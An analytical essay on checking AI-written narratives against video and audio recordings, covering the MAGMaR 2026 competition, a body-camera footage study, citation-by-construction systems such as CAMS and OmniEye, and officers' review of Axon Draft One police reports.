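The MAGMaR 2026 competition used MiRAGE to score articles that AI systems wrote from sets of relevant videos. Each of the 19 requests came with a description of the reader, such as a statistician who wants seat counts and vote shares from the 2025 Canadian election. Some requests could be for information that the videos didn't contain. Four teams entered 16 systems, and three people rated the articles from 1 to 5.

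CRAFT, one of the entries, checks claims against the video as it writes. It cuts long videos into clips of up to two minutes, transcribes the speech and selects the frames that best match the request. A model that accepts both images and text then writes claims, each with a timestamp and a label for the type of evidence. An entailment model scores each claim from 0 to 1 against the video segment it cites. A score below 0.05 marks the claim as unsupported, and one between 0.05 and 0.5 marks it as weak enough to retry. Two other models look for claims that contradict each other and explain how to repair them. The model that wrote the claims then revises them, for up to four rounds.

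Bhosale and colleagues added the parts of CRAFT one at a time and averaged six MiRAGE scores after each addition. The basic system scored 0.518. Adding the loop that checks claims against the video raised the average to 0.535, writing claims in atomic form raised it to 0.673, and adding the speech transcripts raised it to 0.739. The video check contributed the least, considerably less than the transcripts, so this result gives it little support. The order of the additions may matter, though, because the checking loop had only long, compound claims to work on when the team measured its effect.

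The absolute scores also depend heavily on the judge. CRAFT's information recall was 0.81 with the model the team used during development, but its submission averaged 0.36 with the competition's official judge. Its best entry came 12th of 16 in the human ratings and received none of the raters' 57 votes for the best article.

People and MiRAGE often preferred different articles. The entry with the highest human rating came from *MARQUIS* (2026), which breaks a request into questions, answers each from the video evidence and combines the answers. *TRACE* (2026), which builds a text timeline of each video before it selects frames, came second by 0.008 points. Some of their scores, with those of CRAFT's best entry and the organizers' baseline, are as follows:

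| System | Human rating (1–5) | InfoF1 | CiteF1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARQUIS, repeated questions | 3.83 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| TRACE, fourth entry | 3.83 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Organizers' baseline | 3.09 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| TRACE, first entry | 2.58 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| CRAFT, third entry | 2.54 | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Martin, Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to missing evidence. When the videos don't answer a question, the question-based systems decline to answer. The human raters rewarded this, but MiRAGE counts the refusal as missing information. On the leaderboard, people rated TRACE's fourth entry far above its first, although the first did better on both automatic scores. This doesn't support the claim in *TRACE* that the automatic scores are a reliable substitute for human judgment, which is based on the system's high marks from both people and MiRAGE. In a police report, admitting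 that the footage doesn't show something is surely better than guessing, and a useful score should reflect that.

All the competing systems converted the videos into text before reasoning about them. For example, the part of *MARQUIS* that writes the article receives claims, notes or answers from an earlier stage, but never the videos themselves. The competition therefore doesn't show how well a system would do if it reasoned from the video throughout.

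### A test on police footage

The study by Mustafa and Husain used recordings closer to the ones that matter most here, and it gave the verifier the footage itself. Its 27 recordings run from 26 seconds to nearly 16 minutes and cover 16 types of event, including Taser use, handcuffing, foot chases and medical emergencies. The annotators labelled only what they could see or clearly hear. For example, one type of event is officers mistaking a victim for a suspect. An event counts only as a restraint until it is shown or stated in the footage that the restrained person is the victim.

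A fixed model first divides each recording into chapters. The system under test then lists the events in each chapter with their start and end times, and transcribes the speech, labelling the speaker of each line as an officer, a member of the public or someone else. GPT-5, which receives only this text, assigns the events to types and determines who did what to whom. It can't add, remove or retime events. Finally, a verifier, Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro, checks one event at a time against the video and audio. It must reject the event if any material detail is absent, contradicted, seriously mistimed or too unclear to establish.

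The researchers compared four pipelines that used sound and one that didn't:

| Pipeline | Event F1 | Unsupported events | Utterances given the wrong role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hybrid (the researchers' own) | 63.1 | 13.6% | 27.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6 | 14.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 52.0 | 21.7% | 36.2% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 49.7 | 29.5% | 47.6% |
| Hybrid without its audio component | 56.5 | 13.9% | not applicable |

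Event F1 measures how well a system's events match the annotators' events in type and time. In every pipeline with sound, wrong speaker roles were more common than unsupported events. Mustafa and Husain conclude that a person should check every output against the footage before using it in a record.

Removing the audio component lowered the hybrid's event F1 by 6.6 points but hardly changed its share of unsupported events. This suggests that sound helps a system find events more than it helps it avoid false ones. But the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of audio, because the chapters came from video and audio in both versions and GPT-5 also used the transcript when it was available.

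Every pipeline did worse on longer recordings. The hybrid's event F1 was 68.3 on recordings under two minutes and 53.0 on those over five minutes. On three recordings that were mostly shouting or crowd noise, the four pipelines that used sound scored between 37.8 and 49.7. The annotators labelled only 53 events in the whole set, so these samples are small. The drop on longer recordings is still worrying for anyone who wants to process a four-hour recording, because the longest group here ran only from five to 16 minutes.

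The results have other limitations. Two AI models proposed the reference events and two people corrected them, so the people may have missed events that neither model suggested. Any missed events would affect event F1 but not the share of unsupported events, because the verifier judged each event from the recording without seeing the reference labels. News outlets published 24 of the recordings. The researchers removed the captions and any footage that had been inserted, but they couldn't restore what editors had cut. The models may also have been trained on the clips or on news reports about them. The researchers ran each pipeline only once and used the footage to help develop the prompts. The events are also much simpler than many of the claims in a police report. An event can record that an officer handcuffed someone, but not that the person had agreed to come quietly.

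### How reliable the police study's verifier was

The accuracy of the unsupported rates depends on the accuracy of the verifier that produced them. Mustafa and Husain tested the verifier against two people's labels for 100 events, 25 from each pipeline that used sound. It agreed with the final labels on 96 events, and Cohen's kappa was 0.90 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.98).

The verifier accepted one of 25 unsupported events, an error rate of 4%. With so few cases, the 95% interval for this rate runs from 0.7% to 19.5%. Suppose a narrative has 200 claims, of which 27 are unsupported (about the hybrid's rate). A verifier would accept about one of those 27 at a 4% error rate and about five at 19.5%.

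The human reviewers judged only 15 of the 25 events plainly unsupported. The study's strict rule also counted ten borderline cases as unsupported, five with partial support and five too unclear to decide. The published rates therefore include some events that happened but that the system described or timed wrongly. The rule is reasonable for evidence, but it makes the systems appear to invent more than they do.

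The 100 events were chosen for variety, so they don't show how accurate the verifier would be on a typical batch. The researchers also didn't test it separately on noisy or long recordings, where the pipelines had the most trouble. Even so, 96 out of 100 is a strong result for a model working directly from video and audio.

### The cost of long recordings

Video takes far more computing power than text. In early experiments for WikiVideo, Martin, Kriz and colleagues had difficulty processing even one video of more than five minutes at one frame per second, using eight GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At that rate, a four-hour recording has 14,400 frames. Checking 200 claims against all of them would mean processing 2.88 million frames.

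The usual reply is that a verifier needs only the relevant part of the recording for each claim. If software finds the right two minutes for every claim, the total falls to 24,000 frames. Hardware is also less of an obstacle than it was in 2025. The pipelines in the police study took between 24 and 39 seconds to process each minute of footage, so processing the recording of the 40-minute inspection would take 16 to 26 minutes. That covers generating the events and the transcript, but verifying them would take additional time.

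Finding the right two minutes is difficult, and text currently seems to be the best index. In the MAGMaR competition's search task, where systems ranked more than 110,000 videos by relevance, the winner searched only written summaries and captions. It scored 0.848 on nDCG@10, a measure of how well the top ten results are ranked, compared with 0.759 for the best system that searched the videos directly. Martin, Zhang and colleagues caution that the winner's advantage may come from how it reordered its results.

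To find something that nobody mentions, like the closed valve, software has to search the images instead. CRAFT does this by comparing each sampled frame with the wording of the request. Bhosale and colleagues halved the number of frames to 64 and compared selecting them by relevance with taking them at regular intervals. Selecting by relevance raised information precision from 0.775 to 0.822 but lowered recall from 0.775 to 0.743, because it sometimes dropped useful evidence. In the inspection recording, dropping a frame that shows the valve could make the true claim about it look unsupported.

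Some claims need more than one stretch of video. When a model can process only one video at a time, Martin, Walden and colleagues give each claim its best score from any single source:

support for a claim = highest support from any one source

They acknowledge that this gives no credit to claims that combine evidence from several sources. The same problem arises when a verifier divides one recording into windows. It is worse for a claim like "The engineer never touched the valve", which no single window can establish. A verifier would have to examine the whole recording and accept the claim only if the engineer's hands were in view throughout or someone said the engineer hadn't touched it. Most narratives probably contain few such claims, so examining the whole recording for each one would be practical.

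### When the verifier mishears or misses something

A verifier that works from the recording avoids speech recognition errors but makes its own errors in interpreting the audio and video. Early results were poor. Martin, Walden and colleagues asked a small open model, with seven billion parameters, whether videos supported individual claims. Its F1 was 41.7 out of 100, and it separated supported from unsupported claims at close to chance level. A text model of similar size scored 83.1 when it checked claims against the human-written article instead. This task was easier because a person had already worked out what the videos showed.

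Training the video model on 1,988 labelled claims raised its F1 substantially, to 76.9. The more capable verifier in the police study agreed with people on 96 of 100 events without any training on body-camera footage. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but the 2025 figure is a poor guide to what current models can do.

However, listening isn't always better than reading a transcript. When Bhosale and colleagues replaced CRAFT's main model, which reads transcripts, with one that accepts audio, the average score fell from 0.739 to 0.656. They suggest that names, dates and numbers are easier to recover and check in writing. The two models also differ in other ways, so the audio may not explain the whole drop, but the transcript is still worth keeping.

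A better approach is to give the verifier both the transcript and the audio and have it report any disagreement. If the transcript has "I did sign off the pump" and the verifier hears "I did not sign off the pump", a person can replay those few seconds. This works best when the verifier and the speech recognizer are different models, since two copies of the same model are likely to mishear the same words. But if a loud pump drowned out the "not", both models may miss it, and the verifier won't flag the passage for a person to replay.

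## The case for tying each claim to a time span as it is written

Checking a finished narrative means searching for sources that the system had while writing but did not keep track of. When a model writes that the manager asked for a written report, the request is somewhere in its input. If the system kept the link, nobody would have to look for the request again. Supporters of this view would therefore have the system select time spans before writing, instead of finding them afterwards. It would then write only from those spans and store which span each sentence came from.

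If a claim's time span isn't recorded when the claim is written, finding it later is hard. *Topic-to-Timestamp Alignment by Constrained Evidence Selection* (Yılbırt, Litvak and Färber, 2026) tested how well software could find when 420 topics from 200 municipal meetings came up. The retrieval method put the right passage among its top five results only half the time, and the best system came within 30 seconds of the true start for 34.3% of topics. A topic heading is vaguer than a claim, so finding the source of a claim may be easier.

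Yılbırt and colleagues also found that models shouldn't write times themselves. They kept the retrieval the same and had a small model either write a timecode or choose a retrieved passage by its label, so that software could look up the stored time. Choosing a label cut the average error from 1,048.7 to 761.0 seconds and unusable answers from 33 to one. An average error of nearly 13 minutes is still far too large, but each cited time now belongs to a real passage. In the invented inspection, the narrative cites 05:10 for a request made at 35:40. If the system had written that claim from the request and copied the stored time, the citation would be right.

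*Attribute First, then Generate* (Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) sets out the select-then-write method for text. A model marks useful passages, groups them into sets that each suit one sentence, and writes a sentence from each set. The marked passages serve as the citations. Annotators checking news summaries took 22 seconds with these citations, compared with 47 seconds with citations to whole documents.

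### Copying spans without rewriting them

The strictest version of this approach copies spans and writes nothing new. Shah, Leake and colleagues (2026), in *RankCut*, built such a system for video editors who need to shorten interviews, lectures and meetings. It works from a transcript in which every sentence has a start and an end time:

1. A language model summarizes the transcript to list the topics, names and decisions worth keeping.
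2. The model turns this summary and the editor's instructions into a written selection rule.
3. The model applies the rule to about 50 sentences at a time, ranks them, and labels each one green (include), yellow (review) or red (leave out).

Ordinary software then removes near-duplicates, fills the requested duration and keeps the clips in their original order. The editor can accept, trim or reject each clip on the timeline before the software assembles them. Because the model only chooses sentences, it can't invent a quote or a timecode.

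Each sentence also gets a confidence score based on its rank r among the N sentences in its window:

score = 1 − (r − 1) ÷ (N − 1)

The top sentence in every window scores 1, even if nothing in that window matters. The score therefore helps an editor choose between sentences but does not measure whether a sentence is accurate.

Shah and colleagues tested the system with 11 experienced editors. Each editor cut three clips of five to six minutes down to one minute, once by hand, once with a fully automatic cut and once with the markers. Their median ratings, out of 5, were as follows:

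| Rating | By hand | Automatic cut | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Quality | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Trust | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Coherence | 4 | 3 | Not rated |
| Control | Not rated | 4 | 4 |

The editors clearly found the markers efficient. The paper concludes that they reported higher trust than with manual editing, but manual editing has the higher median in these ratings. The study also didn't count errors, and the editors read each full transcript before they began, which would take hours for a long recording.

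Copied words can still mislead when their context is missing. When the editor's instructions limited the automatic cut to one speaker, it often left out the lead-in to a remark, so an answer such as "Yes, by Friday" could appear without its question.

### Keeping a quote with every claim

A police report or clinical note has to be continuous prose, so a system that generates one must rewrite what it selects from the recording. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) describes a way to rewrite text without losing the link to its sources. The paper's system, CAMS, summarizes sets of news articles in five steps.

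First, a language model splits each article into claims. For each claim it returns a version that makes sense on its own and a word-for-word quote from the article. The model never reports the quote's position, because models miscount positions. Software searches the article for the quote and drops the claim if it can't find a close enough match.

Second, the system groups claims that state the same fact, and each group keeps the positions of all its quotes. It merges two claims only if they entail each other, since claims with similar wording, such as "30 killed" and "47 killed", can state different facts. The system also flags pairs that contradict each other.

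Third, it selects groups that are important, well supported by their own quotes and not repetitive. Fourth, a language model rewrites the selected claims as prose and ends each sentence with the labels of the groups it used. Software converts those labels into positions in the articles.

The last step checks each sentence in two ways. The first check tests whether the cited passages entail the whole sentence. The second splits the sentence into atomic facts and tests whether the passages entail each one, which can catch an extra clause that the first check missed. The system tries to repair a failing sentence up to twice and deletes it if it still fails.

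Guan separates what this design guarantees from what it only encourages. Every sentence is certain to lead to a real passage, however badly the models perform. Whether the passage supports the sentence depends on the models. Three annotators judged 255 claims from each of three systems, seeing only the material that each system cited:

| System | What it cites | Claims fully supported | Time to check a claim |
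|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary language model | Passages | 68% | 31 seconds |
| *Attribute First* | Selected spans | 82% | 14 seconds |
| CAMS | Spans attached to claims | 89% | 9 seconds |

Citing short spans instead of passages accounts for most of the time saved. Writing from the spans has only a modest effect on accuracy. When Guan had the same system add citations after writing, their precision was 79%, compared with 84% for the original design. The larger difference was that 11% of sentences then had no citation.

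CAMS takes 75 seconds per summary, compared with 10 for the ordinary model, and costs about eight times as much to run. It saves a reader 22 seconds per claim, so checking three claims makes up for the extra 65 seconds. The extra time and expense are worthwhile for a document that people will check.

### Applying the method to a transcript

CAMS has been tested only on English news, but most of its design would work on a transcript. Software could look up the start and end times of the words in each quote and store them with the speaker's name. The contradiction flags would be especially useful, because speakers often correct themselves. On news stories chosen because their sources disagreed, CAMS reported both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 18% for the ordinary model. For a consultation, the same step could produce "The clinician recommended the treatment and later withdrew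 it", with a citation for each half.

The risks would probably be greater with speech. Guan measured how often several of the steps fail on news:

| Failure | Rate on news | Why speech may be harder |
|---|---|---|
| The quote doesn't support the claim | 10%, or 6% after filtering | People leave sentences unfinished |
| The model restores the wrong name, time or place | 12% | Speakers say "he" and "it" more often |
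| The software finds the wrong occurrence of the quote | 4% | People repeat short phrases |
| The system merges different claims | 3% | The same words may describe a different moment |

The last problem needs a change to the design. Two people may say the same thing with different authority, even at the same moment, so a version for recordings should merge claims only when the speaker and the occasion also match.

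The 40-minute inspection is also longer than the sets of articles, which averaged about 1,200 words, or eight minutes of speech. The model found 21 claims in an average article of 430 words. At that density, the inspection would produce about 290 claims to group and compare.

Changing the grouping would not fix an error in the transcript. The transcript of the inspection has "I did sign off the pump", so the system would match that quote exactly and cite it as support for the false claim. It would also leave out the closed valve, because nobody said anything about it that the model could quote.

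### Looking again before citing

Keita, Srbinovska and colleagues (*OmniEye*, 2026) try to avoid both problems by going back to the footage. They worked with the police department in Rochester, New York, to develop OmniEye, a system for searching police body-camera recordings. It runs entirely on the department's own computers, and the department is introducing it in stages.

OmniEye divides each recording into 30-second windows that overlap by five seconds, so each window starts 25 seconds after the last. A recording of T seconds has (T − 5) ÷ 25 windows, rounded up. The inspection has 96 windows, and a four-hour recording has 576. A model examines 30 frames and the sound from each window together, then writes a description, a transcript and a set of labels, such as whether anyone has drawn a weapon. Software stores these records in a searchable database.

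When a reviewer asks a question, an agent (a model that can search and use other tools) looks for relevant windows in the database. It can't cite them yet. It must first run the model again on a window's frames and audio with the question in mind, because the original record may not mention what the reviewer wants to know. The agent can do this up to six times per question. Software then filters the draft answer:

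citations kept = citations in the draft that point to windows re-examined for this question

The filter deletes all other citations, along with any claims that relied on them. A verifier then checks the draft against the records of the re-examined windows and removes claims that those records don't support.

In an example from Keita and colleagues, a reviewer asks whether any officer drew a firearm during a shift. The search returns nine windows. The agent re-examines six and gets "yes" for four, "no" for one and "unsure" for one. Its draft cites five windows, including one that it never re-examined. The filter removes that citation and the sentence that relied on it, so the reviewer gets an answer with four citations that link to the relevant footage.

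Keita and colleagues write that re-examination "makes an unsupported citation impossible rather than merely discouraged". The filter doesn't justify this claim, because it tests only whether the model examined a window, and the model can misunderstand a window it has examined. In the firearm example, the window that came back "no" is on the list of re-examined windows, so the filter would accept a citation to it. In searches for specific events, a separate rule prevents this by letting the agent cite only windows that came back "yes", but a wrong "yes" would still be accepted. The verifier offers limited protection because it compares the draft with written records, not the footage. If the model mishears a word, both the record and the draft may contain the mistake.

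Re-examining the recording is still better than trusting a transcript. A model that listens to the engineer again with the question "Did the engineer sign off the pump?" may hear the "not" it missed the first time. A question about the valve could lead it to the frames that show the valve closed. However, the agent can re-examine only what its search finds, and the search depends on records that the model wrote before anyone asked the question. In the firearm example, the agent also left three of the nine windows unexamined.

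A more basic gap for anyone who wants a narrative is that the rule applies only to answers to questions. OmniEye also writes debrief reports that cite windows, but it composes them from the stored records without examining the footage again.

### What the OmniEye evaluation measured

The main evaluation measured how well OmniEye sorts footage for review. Keita and colleagues sampled 1,000 recordings from more than 90,000, and two annotators independently marked which of 500 windows were worth reviewing. The first marked 278 and the second 59. Their agreement was low (Cohen's kappa of 0.171), mostly because the second annotator had a much higher threshold.

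OmniEye's ranking was useful despite this. The first annotator gave high priority to 60% of the 25 windows that OmniEye scored as most unusual, compared with 18% of all 500 windows. Its categories were less reliable. A reviewer who skipped everything labelled "Boring" would have missed 147 of the 278 windows that the first annotator wanted to review.

None of this shows whether OmniEye's citations are correct. The only test of the question-answering agent used two recordings and a police review form with eight questions. All 16 answers had citations with timestamps, which Keita and colleagues present as evidence that the filter works from end to end. They don't report checking whether the cited footage supported the answers. Someone could have checked this quickly by watching the footage, and it's the test that matters most for a system that relies mainly on citations to guard against false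 statements.

### Records that reveal tampering

A citation is also worth little if someone can quietly change the record behind it. OmniEye protects its records with a *hash chain*. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and changing even one character of the data gives a different fingerprint. For window i, the system computes:

hᵢ = SHA-256(f, i, oᵢ, tᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Here f is the hash of the source file, oᵢ is what the model originally wrote about the window, tᵢ is when the system processed it and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous window's hash. If someone later edits the record for window 12, its new hash won't match the one stored with window 13, so a check of the chain will show where the break is.

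Officers can correct the model's records, but the system keeps the original and logs who made each change. The log also includes the agent's answers and the windows it re-examined, and a second chain protects it. A defense lawyer could find out whether a disputed sentence came from the model or from an officer.

The chain protects a false record just as well as a true one. Someone with full control of the database could also change a record and recompute every hash after it, so a department should regularly file the latest hash with an outside body, such as a court.

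### Stiffer prose and lost connections

The evidence is mixed on critics' worry that writing from preselected spans makes a text read like a list. Shah and colleagues' editors gave automatic cuts a lower median coherence score than manual ones, but those cuts only join existing speech. When a model rewrites the spans, the problem seems to disappear. Annotators gave Slobodkin and colleagues' summaries 4.9 out of 5 for fluency, compared with 4.7 for summaries written in the usual way. It probably helps that the model sees its earlier sentences as it writes, which made about 30% of the 113 sentences the researchers examined more cohesive.

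The smoother writing is less well supported by its citations, because the model tends to add details from outside the selected spans. In the same test, annotators found that the citations fully supported 79.9% of sentences, compared with 89.3% for the system that cited whole documents. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since a whole document is bound to support more than a short span. About 42% of the sentences without full support had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same sentence of the source or the next one. For a recording, playing a few extra seconds on either side of each span would recover many of these details.

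Very short spans can also cause problems. *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026) kept the instructions the same and varied the size of the pieces a model could cite, from one sentence to 16. Guan reports its finding that citations were worse when the model had to cite single sentences, because this separates statements that depend on one another.

Connections between distant spans are harder to preserve. CAMS allows a sentence to cite several groups of claims, so it could write "Repairs cannot begin before Thursday" and cite both the remark that repairs must wait for a part and the later remark that the part will come on Thursday. But it would first have to select both, and neither looks important without the other. Its measured advantage is on the easier problem of finding several sources for the same fact. In such cases, CAMS found 64% of the sources, compared with 38% for *Attribute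 First*. When Guan removed the grouping step, CAMS found 31%.

### "Nobody objected"

Claims about absence are the hardest to tie to a time span. Suppose the manager says at 20:00 that the pump could run anyway, and the narrative adds, "Nobody objected." No specific span shows this, because an objection could have come at any point in the next 20 minutes.

A system that copies spans can't make this claim. CAMS would find no quote for it, and its final check should delete the sentence if the model wrote it anyway. OmniEye's filter would accept a citation to any re-examined window, including 30 seconds of silence. OmniEye allows at most six re-examinations, which together cover at most three of the 20 minutes.

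An ordinary verifier isn't much help with claims that something did not happen. *LLMpedia* (2026), which checks encyclopedia articles written by a language model, instructs its verifier to answer "insufficient", never "refuted", when the evidence doesn't address the claim. This is sensible for a claim such as "The manager asked for a report", because the evidence may be somewhere else. Under the same rule, a verifier can refute "Nobody objected" if it finds one clear objection, but it can't support the claim however many windows without an objection it checks. But a recording is finite, so if a checker has examined all of the relevant part and found no objection, that is evidence that the recording doesn't contain one.

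Searching the video for an objection can also produce a false match. *Moment of Untruth* (2025) explains that standard systems for finding moments in video assume that every event in a query occurs, so they return a span for "someone objects" even if nobody does. The paper proposes training such systems to reject queries for events that aren't in the video, which a checker needs to be able to do here.

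A checker first needs to decide what would count as an objection. A refusal, a warning or a request to wait probably should count, and a shaken head might. Many readers would count the engineer's "I did not sign off the pump" if it came after the manager's remark, and on that reading the claim would be false.

The checker then asks the same specific question about every window from 20:00 to the end: does anyone refuse, warn or ask to wait? Fox and colleagues found that this kind of change helps with a related problem, detecting facts missing from clinical notes. Models caught more omissions when they listed the facts in the transcript and looked for each one in the note than when they were asked whether anything was missing. Still, the more sensitive of two such listing methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had omissions.

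With OmniEye's windows, the last 20 minutes require 48 checks. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁴⁸, or about 38%. That is tolerable because a person can replay a flagged window in 30 seconds. A missed objection is worse because no flag prompts anyone to replay the window. The checker should also list every window where the speech is unclear or someone is out of view, because it can't rule out an objection there.

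If no window contains an objection, the narrative can say, "No objection is audible between 20:00 and 40:00", and cite the whole period. It should name any gaps. The system should store the result for each window so a reader can see that it checked all 48. Before anyone relies on the sentence, a person should listen to the minute or two after the manager's remark, where an objection is most likely.

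## The case for review by a responsible person

Each method described so far leaves some passages for a person to replay. Supporters of review by a responsible person would have that person check the whole narrative and hold them accountable for it. Ideally the reviewer is someone who was present, such as the officer who answered the call or the clinician who saw the patient, and who can correct the text from memory as well as from the recording.

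Being present matters because much of what people communicate makes no sound. Christian Quinn, a former deputy police chief, says in RTI International's *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* (2026), a podcast funded by the US Department of Justice, that nonverbal communication is "often of greater value than what is said". Someone who is lying may sweat or keep looking around. Draft One works from audio, so it can't report these signs unless an officer mentions them.

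If the engineer reviewed the narrative of the 40-minute inspection, they would know at once that they hadn't signed off the pump, even if the transcript was wrong. They would probably remember that it was the manager who wanted to run it anyway, and they may have seen the closed valve. The engineer could therefore settle three claims that a transcript check can get wrong, without playing the recording. They would have no particular reason to notice the wrong timestamp on the request for a written report. The manager might be a worse reviewer, because the narrative attributes one of the manager's remarks to the engineer, and the manager may now regret making it.

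Clinicians have the same advantage. If a scribe's note of a telephone consultation records a physical examination, the clinician who made the call will know that none took place. Having taken part in the consultation should help most with omissions, which automated judges could barely detect.

The other half of the argument is about responsibility. A police spokesperson in Boulder, Colorado, told Westword, a Denver newspaper, that every report is "100 percent the responsibility" of its officer. The City of Boulder acknowledges that Draft One's narratives can contain mistakes and relies on officers to review them and sign off. A court can ask an officer how they know something, and Police1, a trade publication, argues that every word of a report reflects what the officer can testify to under oath. Quinn thinks one of the worst outcomes would be an officer testifying, "I don't know, the AI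 wrote that, I signed it."

### How an officer reviews a Draft One report

Axon also makes the officer responsible. According to Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), it is "YOUR responsibility to carefully review the draft". The process has six steps:

1. The officer chooses one or more recordings, which the software has already transcribed. A draft is available about five minutes after a recording stops.
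2. The officer enters the type of incident, the severity of any charge and whether there was an arrest, and picks a length of between about 200 and 800 words.
3. If the department allows it, the software suggests details that the transcript may lack, and the officer can type or dictate notes.
4. A language model writes a draft from the transcripts and the notes.
5. The officer edits the draft, with the recording and its transcript available beside the text.
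6. The officer types their name under a statement that they have reviewed the report, then copies or submits it.

In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs*, a paper from Axon, Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge both transcription errors and speaker misattribution, so the reviewer has a lot to check. Their main safeguard is a placeholder marked "INSERT", which the model writes where the transcript lacks something the report needs. The officer can't submit the report until they have dealt with every placeholder. Departments can add two other safeguards. One inserts absurd sentences, such as a claim that a spy network consisted of highly trained squirrels, and blocks the report until the officer removes them. The other requires the officer to change between 10% and 40% of the words.

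These safeguards show that an officer has edited the draft, but not that they have checked it against the recording. An officer could pass every test and leave all the false claims in place. Anyone can delete the sentences about squirrels without opening the recording. A 10% threshold requires changing 40 words of a 400-word draft, and moving words and filling in placeholders count towards it.

Many departments don't want even these limits. *Police Departments Shouldn't Allow Officers to Use AI to Draft Police Reports* (Stanley, 2024), a white paper from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quotes Axon's chief executive as saying that most agencies wouldn't use the absurd sentences. Draft One is also off by default for felonies and arrests, but an Axon executive said that most agencies using it at the time had turned it on for all incidents.

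An officer who doubts a sentence can check it against the recording, but has to find the right moment first. Axon's guide describes no links from sentences in the draft to times in the recording. Some users may not be able to play the recording at all, because the default settings for a new user role allow generating drafts from transcripts but not watching or listening to the evidence. An administrator can change this, and surely should, because a reviewer with only the transcript has to rely on memory to notice that it left out a "not".

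The officer's notes make later checking harder because the model works them into the draft and Axon doesn't store them. A sentence such as "The man smelled of alcohol" may be true and come from the officer, although nothing in the recording supports it. Axon's log records only whether the officer provided notes.

Axon also advises officers to describe aloud what they see while the camera is running. This gives the software more material, but it can put the officer's interpretation into the evidence. If an officer says "He's reaching for something", the audio supports the claim that the officer said so. Someone would have to watch the video to find out whether the man was reaching for anything.

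### What the signature certifies

In Axon's default statement, the officer says they believe the report is "an accurate representation of my recollection of the reported events". This is a different standard from support in the recording, and a claim can meet one without meeting the other. The Associated Press reported that when the Oklahoma City sergeant tried Draft One, the draft included another officer's remark about the color of the suspects' car, which the sergeant didn't remember hearing. The recording supported the claim that someone made the remark, but an officer who signed the default statement under that draft would be claiming to remember something they didn't. It would be more honest to write, "On the recording, another officer can be heard giving the color of the car."

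Officers may also sign before they finish editing. A police spokesperson in Aurora, Colorado, told Westword that officers typically copy the draft into a Word document before editing it. Draft One requires a signature before an officer can copy more than half of a draft. An officer who works in this order therefore makes most of their edits after declaring that they have already made "any necessary edits."

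### Errors that officers found

In Heber City, Utah, software wrote in a police report that an officer had turned into a frog. *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) quotes a sergeant there as saying that this was when the department learned the importance of correcting such reports. Anyone could spot that error without the footage, but the invented threat in the ABC case was plausible, and the officer found it by reviewing the recording.

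The same article quotes an investigation that Forbes published in July 2026, based on police emails from Lafayette, Indiana. Officers there complained that Axon's Form One, which fills in parts of a report such as names and addresses, got names and license plates wrong even when people stated them clearly on camera. One officer wrote that a form that used to take 30 seconds now took three minutes. Axon said that Lafayette had early access to an unfinished product. Because the complaints were about Form One, the emails don't show how often Draft One makes mistakes. They do show that officers can catch errors in names and numbers, and that correcting them takes time.

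The best evidence on whether Draft One saves officers time comes from a randomized controlled trial in Manchester, New Hampshire. Ian Adams, a criminologist and former police officer, ran the trial with colleagues. They compared when officers started and filed their reports, and found that those with Draft One were no faster. Techdirt reports that these officers spent time fixing inaccuracies and adding facts that the software had missed.

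Adams says in RTI International's podcast that about half of the officers nevertheless told the researchers that the tool had saved them time. Kulkarni and colleagues report a saving of 21.93 minutes per report, or 41.81% of the usual writing time, but users estimated that saving themselves, so the officers' answers cast doubt on it.

Clinical scribes seem to do a little better. The ACLU quotes Adams's summary of a 2026 study by Rotenstein and colleagues, which found that scribes saved clinicians about 13 minutes per eight hours of scheduled appointments. A clinician who saw 13 patients in that time and spent one extra minute checking each note would lose the entire saving. This is a problem for anyone who relies on human review, because these products are sold as a way to save time and careful checking is slow. Quinn expects people to be vigilant at first and then become complacent, as they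 do with satellite navigation.

### Ninety-two senior officers and 80 reports

Police reports usually go to a supervisor after the officer has finished. Adams and colleagues tested whether supervisors notice a difference when AI has helped write a report. They recruited 92 officers of at least sergeant rank, who had been responsible for approving reports for an average of 21.8 years. These reviewers produced 354 evaluations of 80 reports from a randomized controlled trial, without being told which 20 had been drafted with Draft One.

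They did no better than chance at guessing which reports were AI-assisted (AUC 0.50). They gave the two kinds of report similar scores for overall quality, but rated the AI-assisted ones lower on accuracy (p = .038). Adams estimates that this difference would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th.

Adams describes this result as a difference in "perceived accuracy", and neither the study's abstract nor the ACLU's account mentions reviewers having the footage. If they didn't have it, they could judge whether a report seemed accurate, perhaps from contradictions or missing details, but they couldn't count its errors.

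The statistics are also fairly weak. The reviewers rated six dimensions, and if the p-value isn't already adjusted for this, a strict correction would require one below about .008. All six estimates favored the conventional reports, which Adams and colleagues treat as further evidence. If each were equally likely to go either way, independently of the others, the probability that all six would point in the same direction is:

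2 × (1/2)⁶ = 1/32, or about .031

But the ratings are unlikely to be independent. A reviewer who thinks a report is inaccurate will probably also think it less useful.

The approval decisions are more worrying. Reviewers approved only about 22% of the reports of each kind, so they weren't approving reports automatically. They rated the AI-assisted reports as less complete, as one would expect when the software can only include what was said, but were no less likely to approve them. The officers who were present had also presumably edited the reports before they entered the study. If the difference in accuracy is real, it is therefore what remained after a first round of human review.

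Axon's own study had a more favorable result, but it measured different qualities. Kulkarni and colleagues had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of reports without knowing which report in each pair an officer had written with the system's help. The AI-assisted reports scored higher for terminology (4.20 against 3.97 out of 5) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75), and about the same for completeness, neutrality and objectivity. The published categories don't include accuracy. The two studies are compatible because a report can read better and still contain more mistakes.

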